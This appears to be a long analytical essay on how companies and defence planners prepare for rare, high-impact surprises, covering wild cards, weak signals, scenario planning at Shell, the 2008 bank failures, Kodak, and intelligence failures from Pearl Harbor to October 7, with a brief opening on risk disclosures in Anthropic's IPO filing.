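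Mowshowitz comes to a similar view after a close reading. He considers most of the text in such filings repetitive boilerplate but thinks some parts deserve attention. He also argues that Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The main passage attributes the worry to "concerns" raised by people inside and outside the company, and it includes no probability. Yet chief executive Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan. If that estimate covered the same period as the British register, the risk would fall in one of the register's top two likelihood bands.

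The prospectus is more useful for its statements about what has already happened than for its warnings about the future. The number of warnings is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

Liability could also make companies less open in what they publish voluntarily. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic warns its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company worried about this might write its next voluntary risk report more cautiously and include fewer numbers that could be quoted in a lawsuit.

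Chakravorti mainly objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a Public Risk Statement, which would draw on a register of AI harms that he compiled with Oxfam. The register has 103 entries from investigations, court cases and other reports, and records who bore the harm. The register would help with harms that companies overlook because they fall on other people, such as the loss of skills among workers who rely too heavily on AI. But because its entries describe harms that have already happened, it would be a poor guide to an unprecedented catastrophe.

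## How corporate foresight works with wild cards, and how well it does

Futurists prepare for unprecedented catastrophes by imagining possible events and asking what a company would do if one occurred. Companies have done this for more than fifty years. The methods are fairly easy to follow, but there is little good evidence that they help.

### Choosing the events

In 1994 the futurist John Rockfellow gave business readers two criteria for a wild card, a probability below one in ten and a high impact on business. The probability limit needs a time period. An event with a 2 per cent chance in any one year would meet this limit in a company's annual plan but not in its ten-year strategy, because its chance over ten years is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>).

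John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American think tank, set a higher standard for impact in his book *Out of the Blue*. *Wild Cards: The Nature of Big Future Surprises* (Petersen, 2001), an article adapted from the book, lists four characteristics of a wild card. It is global in scope and directly affects people's lives; it can disrupt society, for better or worse; no single institution, group or person can control it; and it moves fast. The ruin of one company would not qualify, however unlikely, so a business may find Rockfellow's criteria more practical.

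The German futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller describes a five-step procedure in RAHS's *Thinking about the Future* (2008), a book from Singapore's risk assessment and horizon scanning programme. For the frozen-food wholesaler, it might go like this:

1. The team sets the limits of the study, such as the supply of frozen food over the next ten years.
2. It collects possible wild cards and picks the relevant ones. These might include a week-long national power cut, a sudden ban on the gas in the compressor, and cheap packaging that keeps food fresh without freezing.
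3. It works out what would make each event more or less likely, and what the effects would be.
4. It looks for ways to prevent the event, soften it or profit from it, and for early signs that it is coming.
5. It makes the changes and explains them to the people who have to carry them out.

Steinmüller advises against using only three or four wild cards, because each would then get too much attention. He would start with events that undermine the current plan and include some at the edge of what seems possible. A few "impossible" ones may also be worth including, since people judge what is possible by what they currently know. He also recommends bringing in outsiders, who are less likely to share the team's prejudices.

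Some teams have looked for wild cards in fiction. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (Bengston, 2023) describes a public writing competition, run by a committee of the Finnish parliament, that drew 132 short stories about surprising futures. The European iKNOW project searched science fiction for ideas. Hauptman and Steinmüller point out that science fiction writers and wild card analysts both change one thing about the world and work out what follows.

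### Rating the effects

For the third step, *Out of the Blue* includes a set of criteria called the Arlington Impact Index. Petersen's four characteristics can also serve as a rough scale. The table applies them to the stock market crash of 1929, which Petersen thinks was probably the last fast, unanticipated event to rock the world. The points, from 0 to 2, are illustrative and not Petersen's.

| Characteristic | Points | Reason |
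|---|---|---|
| Global, with direct effects on people | 2 | The depression that followed reached most industrial countries |
| Disruptive | 2 | Banks failed and millions lost their jobs |
| Beyond any one institution's control | 1 | The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could have done more to limit the damage |
| Fast | 2 | American shares lost about 23 per cent in two trading days |

The total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 out of 8. But shares kept falling until the summer of 1932, when they had lost almost 90 per cent of their peak value. An analyst who treats the whole depression as the event might give it no points for speed, which would lower the total to 5.

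Adding the points also hides Petersen's requirement that all four characteristics be present. Multiplying the points fits his definition better. The crash then gets 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 out of 16, while the slow depression gets zero. Neither method measures how badly an event would hurt a company.

Marcus Barber, another futurist, designed his Reference Impact Grid with clients in mind. According to Silva, analysts use it to consider an event's scope and frame of reference, from a single person to the whole world. If a fire destroyed the cold store, for example, the wholesaler would probably go out of business, a few dozen shops would need a new supplier, and the frozen-food industry would hardly be affected. The effect on a company also depends on how well it can respond, so two companies could rate the same event differently and both be right.

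Hauptman, Hoppe and Raban used a more detailed method for European transport. They gathered ideas from publications, interviews and brainstorming sessions, then asked experts to rate 14 wild cards on their likelihood over several periods, their effect on each branch of transport and how vulnerable that branch was. The experts also suggested early warning signs. Separate ratings for each branch help because an ash cloud that grounds aircraft also fills trains. Bengston notes that the exercise took a lot of work from busy people and that the team did it only once. Ratings like these go out of date as the industry changes.

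Indirect effects are harder to rate because there are so many. In a futures wheel, a group writes an event in the middle of a page, puts its direct effects around it, and then adds the effects of those effects. When Bengston and two colleagues used this method for abrupt climate change, the group found more than two hundred effects, some of them wild cards themselves. A register that gives each event a single row has no obvious place for these effects.

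### Looking for early signs

A company that has chosen its wild cards can watch for weak signals, the early and incomplete signs that a large change may be coming. The strategist Igor Ansoff, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that conventional strategic planning works when change is gradual and the signs are strong, but a company facing a surprise needs to start responding before it fully understands the threat.

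In Ansoff's approach, the company first becomes more aware, then more flexible, and finally acts directly. If the wholesaler heard a rumour that the government might ban its cooling gas, it could assign someone to follow the draft rules. If the rumour grew stronger, it could make sure its next compressor would run on two gases. It would replace the old machine only once a ban looked certain. The early steps cost little, so a false alarm does little harm.

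Finding the right signals is much harder than responding to them. Suppose a team sees 1,000 unusual news items in a year, and five of them point to a large change. The team flags four of those five, along with 5 per cent of the other 995. It has about 54 items to investigate, of which only four matter. At two days each, the work takes about 108 days. With a stricter filter, the team might flag two of the five and 1 per cent of the rest, which cuts the list to about 12 items but misses three real signals.

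Silva reports an objection from the researcher Pierre Rossel that almost anything could count as a weak signal unless people have a scenario in mind. Once somebody has imagined a particular wild card, they naturally think of signs that would precede it. So scanning can't replace imagination, and a team will tend to find signs only of the events it has already thought of.

Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2004), in *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, propose what they call a wild card management system, which combines the search for signals with improvisation. Improvising means acting while still forming the plan, with whatever people and equipment are at hand. Improvisation matters most when there were no signals or nobody understood them. But staff can improvise only if they have some spare resources and the authority to use them, and efficient companies tend to cut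 both.

Bengston sorts wild cards by how much warning they give, and recommends a different strategy for each class.

| Class | Warning | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| In plain sight | Similar events have happened before, or experts can see clear signs | Identify, assess and monitor them |
| On the horizon | Few signs, buried in noise | Use imagination: stories, games and scenarios |
| Over the horizon | None that anyone could detect | Build general resilience |

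General resilience is the ability to absorb a shock nobody foresaw. Bengston takes three of its main features from research on ecosystems: diversity, parts that can keep working when others fail, and quick feedback when something goes wrong. The wholesaler could replace its single large cold store with two smaller ones, in different towns and with different makes of compressor. This would help in a fire, a flood, a strike or a disaster the wholesaler had never considered, but it would cost more every year, even when nothing went wrong.

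### Sudden event or unnoticed trend?

In "Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?" (2006), Elina Hiltunen distinguishes wild cards from gradual changes by their speed. A wild card happens so fast that organisations have no time to react, while a gradual change builds up over years but people fail to see it. She applied this test to examples of wild cards in the futures literature and found that many were gradual changes.

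A company may need more resilience after a true wild card, but if the change was gradual, it should ask why nobody noticed the signs, or why nobody listened to the people who did.

In the RAHS volume, Steinmüller disagrees with Hiltunen's choice to leave low probability out of the definition of a wild card. He accepts that nobody can estimate these probabilities objectively. But he argues that surprise and a low perceived probability go together, and that it is easy to claim in hindsight that an event was likely all along. For him, the purpose of wild cards is to accept that everyone has blind spots and to overcome at least some of them.

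A slow build-up can also end in a sudden event. Petersen's example is a sandpile that changes shape slowly as grains fall on it, until one more grain makes it collapse. Steinmüller divides the life of a wild card into a hidden stage, an eruption and a period in which people get used to the result. Hiltunen's test therefore works better if an analyst applies it to the build-up and the eruption separately. The American mortgage market weakened for years before 2008, but Lehman Brothers, one of the country's largest investment banks, collapsed within days.

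### Shell before the oil shock

The best-known success in corporate foresight is Royal Dutch Shell's scenario work before the 1973 oil crisis. Most of the story comes from Pierre Wack, who led that work and published his account in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985.

A scenario is a detailed description of one way the future might turn out. Planners normally write several without trying to say which is right. *Canaries in the Mind*, an essay on the method, recommends two to four, because a single scenario is effectively a forecast and a large number exhausts the people who have to use them. The essay treats scenarios as fictions that help managers notice signs they would otherwise dismiss for contradicting the company's usual thinking.

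In the early 1970s, oil companies expected demand to keep growing and supply to grow with it. Wack's team considered the producing countries' interests. Some of these countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more oil, which would be worth more if they left it in the ground. The team concluded that a sharp price rise was coming, probably before 1975, when an agreement between the companies and the Gulf producers was due to end.

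The planners also identified three conditions that the comfortable forecast depended on. The industry would need to find new oil at an extraordinary rate. The producers would have to pump as much as customers wanted, against their own interests. And no war, cold winter or accident could put extra strain on supplies. The planners called this the "three-miracle" scenario, so managers who rejected their warning had to explain why they expected all three conditions to be met.

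In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, and Arab producers cut their output. By January the official price of Gulf oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack credits the scenarios with helping Shell recognise the new situation and adjust its investments sooner than its competitors. Over the 1970s, Shell went from being one of the weaker large oil companies to one of the strongest.

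The story is weaker as evidence than it sounds. Wack wrote that the first scenarios interested managers without changing what most of them did, and he redesigned the later ones to challenge their assumptions more directly. In a 2012 paper, Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the company's 1970s scenarios. Shell's rise could also have had other causes, such as where it got its oil. One company's success isn't enough to separate these causes, and few people write about scenario teams whose companies did badly.

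Shell wasn't the only one to warn of an oil crisis. In April 1973 James Akins, an American official, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here". The producers' power was growing gradually, and anyone who studied their interests could see it. Shell's planners deserve credit for seeing it, but they did not foresee the sudden event, the October war.

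### How good is the evidence?

Research on wild cards contains far more theory than testing. Of the 71 articles Silva selected in a literature search, 65 per cent were theoretical. The other 25 or so either proposed a method or analysed data. Researchers wrote most of the articles for other researchers, not for companies.

Scenario planners often leave out sudden change. Van Notten, Sleegers and Van Asselt examined 22 scenario studies and, as Bengston reports, found that only half considered any break in a trend. Nearly all of those that did relied on group discussion and intuition, whereas the rest used more formal methods, such as computer models. This is probably because modellers fit their equations to past data, which contain few breaks. A company that moves from workshops to models to make its planning more rigorous may therefore overlook wild cards.

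Goodwin and Wright extend their criticism of forecasting to the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. Revising can remove careless mistakes. But if only one expert in twenty has noticed something important, the other nineteen may persuade her to move her answer towards the average.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are unreliable for very small probabilities. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bank fails within a year, the true chance is one in a thousand, and the price is 1 cent, ten times too high. A trader who knows this can sell the contract for 1 cent, but must set aside another 99 cents in case the bank fails. If it survives, the trader has earned about 1 per cent in a year and might have done better with a savings account.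 Traders therefore have little reason to correct the price, so it doesn't show whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred.

Scenario planning avoids this problem because it doesn't produce a probability, but Goodwin and Wright conclude that it is also problematic for anticipating rare events. They recommend protecting the organisation against bad surprises and making people challenge their own thinking. They suggest adding devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry to Delphi and scenario planning. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to attack the plan. In dialectical inquiry, a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two groups debate the plans. Dialectical inquiry takes longer, but it gives managers an alternative plan as well as objections.

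The strongest evidence for corporate foresight comes from *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* by Rohrbeck and Kum (2018). They assessed several dozen large companies in 2008 and compared how well developed each company's foresight practices were with how much foresight it needed, given how complex and changeable its surroundings were. In 2015, the companies whose practices had matched their needs in 2008 were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their growth in market value was 200 per cent higher.

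The seven-year gap is a strength, because profits in 2015 can't have caused foresight practices in 2008. But good management could have caused both. Suppose half of all companies are well managed and earn a profit margin of 14 per cent, while the other half earn 6 per cent, so the average is 10. Suppose also that foresight has no effect, but nine in ten of the companies that practise it are well managed. Their average margin is then 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 6 = 13.2 per cent, 32 per cent above the overall average and almost exactly the advantage that Rohrbeck and Kum found.

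To rule this out, researchers would have to assign foresight programmes to companies at random, which few boards would accept. The study also measured ordinary business success over several years. A company could succeed in that sense by following trends closely and still be unprepared for a wild card.

### The banks in 2007 and 2008

A company can fail to imagine an event, misjudge its probability, or fail to act on what it knows. Before the financial crisis, banks imagined a fall in house prices, but many misjudged its probability or consequences.

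In August 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers set out five scenarios for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. Gerardi, Lehnert, Sherlund and Willen describe them in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008). In the main scenario, which the analysts gave a probability of 50 per cent, house prices kept rising, but more slowly, and the loans lost 5.6 per cent of their value. In the worst, which they called "meltdown" and gave a probability of 5 per cent, prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years and the loans lost 17.1 per cent.

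The analysts understood the danger quite well, but their worst case was too mild. It assumed three falls of 5 per cent, or about 14 per cent in total, and American house prices eventually fell by more than a quarter. One outcome can't prove that 5 per cent was the wrong probability for a meltdown. But by the end of 2007 Lehman had about $30 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of little more than 3 per cent in the value of its assets could wipe out that capital. Even a 5 per cent chance of a meltdown was therefore a reason for Lehman to change its strategy. It kept buying property, and it went bankrupt in September 2008.

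Other errors were in the models themselves. Banks commonly measured risk by value at risk. A one-day figure of $100 million at 99 per cent confidence means the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. It does not show how much more, which matters most in a catastrophe.

Some models also assumed that losses were less connected than they were. Suppose an investment is made up of ten mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the investor loses money only if at least five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 16,000. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that house prices fall everywhere, in which case each mortgage has a 50 per cent chance of default. If prices don't fall, each has about a 2.6 per cent chance. The average for each mortgage is still 5 per cent, so a bank that checked each one separately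 would notice nothing wrong. But the chance of at least five defaults is now about one in 32, nearly 500 times as high.

The Swiss bank UBS wrote off more than $18 billion in 2007 and explained some of its mistakes to shareholders the following year. Its models used five years of data from a period when the market was mostly growing. For many of its mortgage investments, the bank had bought protection against only the first few per cent of losses, but it treated them as fully hedged. That assumption kept large losses on those investments out of its risk figures, however likely anyone thought a fall in house prices was.

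In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. As with the 20-standard-deviation crash of 1987, a much more likely explanation is that the model was wrong.

### Kodak and digital photography

Kodak failed mainly by not acting on what it foresaw. Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built a digital camera in 1975. In 1981 Vincent Barabba, the company's head of market intelligence, led a study that concluded digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. The forecast was good, though if anything it expected the change a little too early. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

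Digital photography was a gradual change by Hiltunen's test, so Kodak's case shows that a company can fail even with decades of warning. Kodak spent heavily on digital technology, and for a time in the 2000s it sold more digital cameras than any other company in the United States. But it also tried for years to protect its film business, and camera phones then destroyed much of the digital camera market.

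Bengston cites Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, who argue that identifying and monitoring a wild card isn't enough to make leaders act, and that making the event believable is perhaps the biggest challenge. Kodak's position shows why belief matters. Suppose a customer who buys film brings in $60 of profit a year and one who buys digital products brings in $10. A manager who expects the customer to stay with film loses $50 by encouraging the switch. If the customer is going to leave film anyway, the choice is between $10 and nothing, so the manager should encourage the switch. Each calculation is correct under its own assumption, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's film sales has a strong reason to prefer the first.

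## How defence planners prepare for surprise, and when it failed

Defence planners often face an enemy who hides his preparations and offers innocent explanations for the ones that show. Kodak faced no such deception about digital photography. Defence planners have developed several methods for dealing with unlikely attacks and sudden changes. Official inquiries have also examined some of their worst failures, usually in more detail than a failed company would publish.

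### Working back from the event

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for American intelligence analysts, describes high-impact/low-probability analysis, a technique for studying events that most analysts think won't happen. Analysts ask how the event could come about instead of arguing about whether it is likely. The technique resembles a reverse stress test, but it starts from an event in the world rather than the failure of one organisation.

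The fall of the Shah of Iran, an American ally, shows how the technique might work. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation, and five months later the Shah fled. A team that had tried the technique in 1977 could have gone through these steps:

1. Define the outcome precisely. "The Shah loses power within two years" is more useful than "unrest in Iran".
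2. Write several plausible paths to it. Strikes might stop oil exports while soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, or the Shah might fall ill and leave a weak successor.
3. Add events that could trigger or speed up each path, such as a massacre of protesters.
4. List signs that would show each path had begun, such as walkouts in the oilfields or unexplained visits by foreign doctors.
5. Work out what could prevent the outcome or make it less harmful.

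The doctors would have been a good sign to look for, because French specialists had been secretly treating the Shah for cancer since 1974.

According to *High-Impact Low-Probability Analysis*, an online summary of the technique, the method corrects for people's tendency to neglect events that are hard to imagine. But it can also make an event seem too likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave it more than three times the probability that others gave to a break for any reason. A break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion, so it can't be less likely. Analysts can use a vivid scenario to find warning signs, but they shouldn't use it to estimate the event's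 probability.

### Testing the assumptions under a plan

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army. The Army had been projecting current trends up to 30 years ahead, which became much harder to defend when the Soviet empire collapsed. With the new method, planners start from the plan and identify what must be true for it to work.

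The team applied the method to a 1990 draft of the Army's future doctrine and found 23 assumptions, eight of which the draft never stated. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The team inferred it because the doctrine depended heavily on those weapons and didn't discuss what to do if they failed. The table follows this assumption through the five steps. The last entry is an illustration, and the others come from the Army study.

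| Step | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find important assumptions | The plan would have to change significantly if the assumption failed | Long-range weapons will be effective |
| Find the vulnerable ones | A plausible event within the planning period could make the assumption fail | An enemy learns to defeat precision guidance and stealth |
| Set signposts | These events clearly show that the assumption is becoming more or less safe | Someone demonstrates such a defence, then deploys it |
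| Choose shaping actions | These help to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better | Fund research to overcome enemy defences |
| Choose hedging actions | These prepare the organisation now in case the assumption fails | Train some units to fight without long-range weapons |

The Army also assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces. The team didn't count this assumption as important, even though the Army had spent a lot of money preparing for it, because the Army's operations would not change if it had to fight alone. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls the assumptions that a plan depends on "load-bearing".

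To find out what might change, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army should do. One question was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. The team learned from the questions which changes the experts thought would matter, without asking them to predict anything.

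Dewar and colleagues also give planners a rule for timing. An action can wait if the signposts will give enough warning to complete it. Suppose an enemy needs three years to turn a public demonstration into a working defence, and the Army needs eight years to develop an answer. If the Army waits for the demonstration, it will be exposed for five years, so it should start now. It should also start now if the first sign could be a defeat. Their example is the anti-tank weapons that surprised Israel in 1973.

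The team borrows a clear example of hedging from Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that depended on high gas prices. Shell's planners imagined that the Soviet Union might open up and sell cheap gas to Europe. They didn't treat this as a forecast, but Shell worked harder to reduce the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices.

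The method still has some of the problems of a risk register. If the list of vulnerable assumptions gets too long, planners are supposed to drop those with the lowest product of importance and probability. Dewar and colleagues admit that this rule could have removed the possibility that the threat to Western Europe would disappear, as it later did. They recommend cutting as little as possible. They also accept that no short-term result can prove the method works, and they judge it mainly by whether planners find it useful.

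### Shocks and surprising capabilities

An organisation with a well-tested plan can still face an event it isn't built to handle. In *Known Unknowns*, Freier (2008), a former US Army strategist, calls such an event a strategic shock and distinguishes it from a surprise by how much the organisation has to change. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 surprised the United States, but the Pentagon had long prepared for one country's army to invade another. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a shock because they forced the Pentagon to rethink its priorities and develop different skills.

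Freier thinks planners pay too much attention to the mildest and most severe threats. Before 2001, American officials treated ordinary terrorism as a nuisance and nuclear terrorism as a catastrophe worth some preparation. They gave little thought to attacks in between, although terrorist attacks had been getting deadlier for years. He wants planners to examine intermediate points on dangerous trends as well as sudden breaks in them. He also wants them to consider shocks that no enemy intends, such as the collapse of a nuclear-armed state.

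This correction is useful, but the middle of the range contains an enormous number of possibilities, and Freier doesn't explain how to choose among them. He also cites Francis Fukuyama's point that hedging is expensive and no organisation can hedge against everything.

*Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), prepared for a board that advises the Pentagon, examines cases in which an opponent suddenly gains a new military ability. The opponent may adopt a new technology, deploy a familiar one faster than expected, or find a new use for something old. The study divides these surprises into "known surprises", for which the evidence is clear but preparation is poor, and "surprising surprises", which are hard to pick out from hundreds or thousands of other possibilities.

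John and Stein conclude that the main problem for governments is usually failing to decide which imagined events deserve action, and rarely failing to imagine them. The study proposes a permanent office to compare possible threats for the defence secretary. The office would pick a few worrying ones, use simulations or prototypes to find out what an enemy could do, and compare that with American defences. The study also recommends regular use of red teams, groups that play the part of the enemy.

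The study's own choices show how hard it is to prepare for surprise. It lists cyberattacks, attacks in space and nuclear weapons as known surprises, but leaves out biological threats because it focuses on military operations. Yet in March 2020, a COVID-19 outbreak put the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* out of action for weeks.

Sometimes the surprise is mainly in the timing. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it. Other surprises happen because the people who know about a capability rarely talk to policymakers. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had followed Chinese progress through published papers.

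The seventh edition of the British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, published in 2024, covers a much longer period, up to 2055. It examines slow forces such as climate change, ageing populations and competition between great powers. A planner could use it to consider whether a naval base will still be usable in 30 years, but not to predict whether a neighbour will attack next week.

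### Pearl Harbor: signals and noise

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. In March of that year, two American commanders in Hawaii had written that the most likely and dangerous threat to the island was an air raid launched from carriers.

Officials in Washington had other evidence, because codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships were in each. American intelligence officers translated the message in October, but most of them took it for routine spying, since Japanese agents were reporting on ships in other ports too. Nobody sent the message to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor.

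On 27 November the Navy sent Kimmel an explicit war warning. It named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the possible targets but didn't mention Hawaii. The officers who sent it thought the danger to Hawaii was implied, but Kimmel concluded that the attack would come elsewhere. The Army commander in Hawaii received a separate warning and prepared for sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, a radar crew detected the approaching planes, but the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California.

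In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explains the failure to anticipate the attack by distinguishing signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Washington had plenty of signals, but they stood out from the noise only after the attack had shown which evidence mattered. More information would not necessarily have helped, because it would have included more noise as well.

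Freier quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, whose foreword to the book blames "a poverty of expectations", meaning that planners had concentrated on a few familiar dangers. The March report shows that somebody had expected the right danger, but by November it had little influence on what the commanders did. High-impact/low-probability analysis might have helped by linking the imagined raid to signs such as the September request, though someone in Washington would still have had to send that message to Hawaii.

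### The Yom Kippur War: a belief that explained everything

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, during the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. About 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found that military intelligence had held too firmly to the belief, which Israelis came to call "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

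Israeli analysts had good reason to believe that Egypt would wait for the aircraft before going to war, because they had good information about what Egypt's leaders thought. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting. The analysts were in effect using the arrival of the aircraft as a signpost, and after Sadat's decision, the lack of aircraft was no longer a reason to think Egypt would not attack.

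Israel had several warnings. King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir in September that Syrian forces were in position to attack. In early October Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for a war, but his superior didn't pass the report on. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Israel put its regular forces on high alert, but military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low, and the government didn't call up the reserves.

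A simple calculation shows why some of this evidence should have counted for more than the rest. Egypt would have moved troops towards the Suez Canal for either an exercise or an attack, so the movement did little to separate the two. The evacuation was different. Suppose the chance of war was only 2 per cent beforehand, and that the Soviet Union would evacuate families in half of the cases where war was coming but in only 2 per cent of the others. The evacuation should then have raised the chance of war to about 34 per cent:

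(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34

These numbers are invented, and an analyst could have argued that the Soviet Union had quarrelled with its allies. But people who are confident in a belief tend to look for explanations that preserve it. Douglas MacEachin writes in a foreword to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA veteran Heuer, that organisations too often fit new information into their existing model instead of using it to test the model.

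Israel's plans also assumed that intelligence would give about 48 hours' notice of an attack. Its small regular army had to hold the borders until the reserves arrived. In the early hours of 6 October, a well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel of war, and the attack began that afternoon. About 450 soldiers were holding the forts along the canal. In Dewar's terms, early warning was a load-bearing assumption, and Israel had done too little to hedge against its failure.

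### September 11: imagination without a plan

Nearly 3,000 people died on September 11, 2001, when al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and crashed two into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that several parts of the government had held relevant warnings.

| Warning | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| In early 2000, one al-Qaeda suspect had an American visa and another had flown to Los Angeles | CIA | The CIA didn't get them onto a watchlist until August 2001 |
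| In July 2001, an agent in Phoenix suspected that al-Qaeda was sending students to American flight schools | FBI | Headquarters took no action on it before the attacks |
| On 6 August 2001, a briefing described Osama bin Laden as determined to strike in the United States | President Bush | It mentioned possible preparations for hijackings but gave no date, and led to no new defences |
| In mid-August 2001, agents in Minnesota arrested a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui | FBI; the CIA's director also heard of it | Headquarters thought the evidence too weak to seek a warrant to search his laptop |

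The two suspects on the watchlist were among the hijackers. According to a RAND study of how American agencies analyse intelligence, the later reviews focused mainly on relations between the CIA and the FBI and on how the FBI worked. Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame legal and cultural barriers to sharing information. But better sharing would not have been enough by itself, because an analyst with all four warnings would still have needed a reason to connect them.

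The 9/11 Commission considered the most important failure to be one of imagination. This seems to conflict with the Defense Science Board's view that governments mostly fail to choose among events they have already imagined. Some officials had thought of airliners as weapons. In 1994 hijackers had seized a French airliner, apparently intending to crash it in Paris, and American air defence planners had considered similar attacks in exercises.

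The two explanations are easier to reconcile if imagination includes working out the consequences of an idea. The commission noted that after Pearl Harbor, American agencies had developed methods for detecting a surprise attack. Analysts would imagine how an enemy might strike, list the signs, collect information about them and build defences against the worst possibilities. Apart from some work on al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction, the commission found no evidence that analysts had regularly applied these methods to the group. If they had started by imagining a hijacked airliner hitting a building, flight training would have been an obvious sign, and analysts would already have been looking for information like that in the Phoenix report.

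### October 7: the plan that Israel had read

On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian armed group Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence already had a copy of Hamas's plan for the attack.

The Hamas plan, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall", described a mass assault in which rockets and drones would open the way for gunmen on the ground. Israel's security service, Shin Bet, said in its published findings of March 2025 that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not based its own preparations on it. Most officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. According to *The New York Times*, an intelligence analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary.

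The Israeli military's own findings, published in February 2025, describe a long-standing belief that Hamas wanted to avoid a major war and that the fence and good intelligence would contain Hamas. The military expected raids at no more than eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. The night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed that Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. Senior commanders discussed this and other signs, decided that an exercise was more likely than an attack, and didn't put the border on full alert.

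More imagination probably wouldn't have helped, because Hamas had supplied the scenario and its July exercise was close to a perfect signpost. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to decide who will monitor each signpost. Israel had an analyst doing this, but no rule required commanders to act when she reported that the exercise matched the plan. They could have agreed in 2022 to send an extra battalion to the border for a month after any rehearsal of the plan. The border would then have been reinforced even if the colonel still had doubts.

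Israeli military intelligence set up a unit after 1973 to argue against the prevailing view, and the unit still existed in 2023, but it did not prevent the failure either. Langan Riekhof and Lin want policymakers to have their own devil's advocate, partly to make them prepare contingency plans. That might work better than a contrarian among the analysts, because policymakers could respond to an objection by moving troops, though leaders can get used to anyone who always disagrees.

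### Are such failures inevitable?

Inquiries make warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some how the events had ended. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they hadn't known it. Members of an inquiry always know the outcome. They also study the warnings that came true, but not the hundreds of similar warnings that came to nothing.

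False alarms are a large part of the problem. Suppose a country has a 0.5 per cent chance of being attacked in any month. Its analysts raise the alarm before 90 per cent of attacks, but also in 5 per cent of months without an attack. They would then raise about eleven false alarms for every true one.

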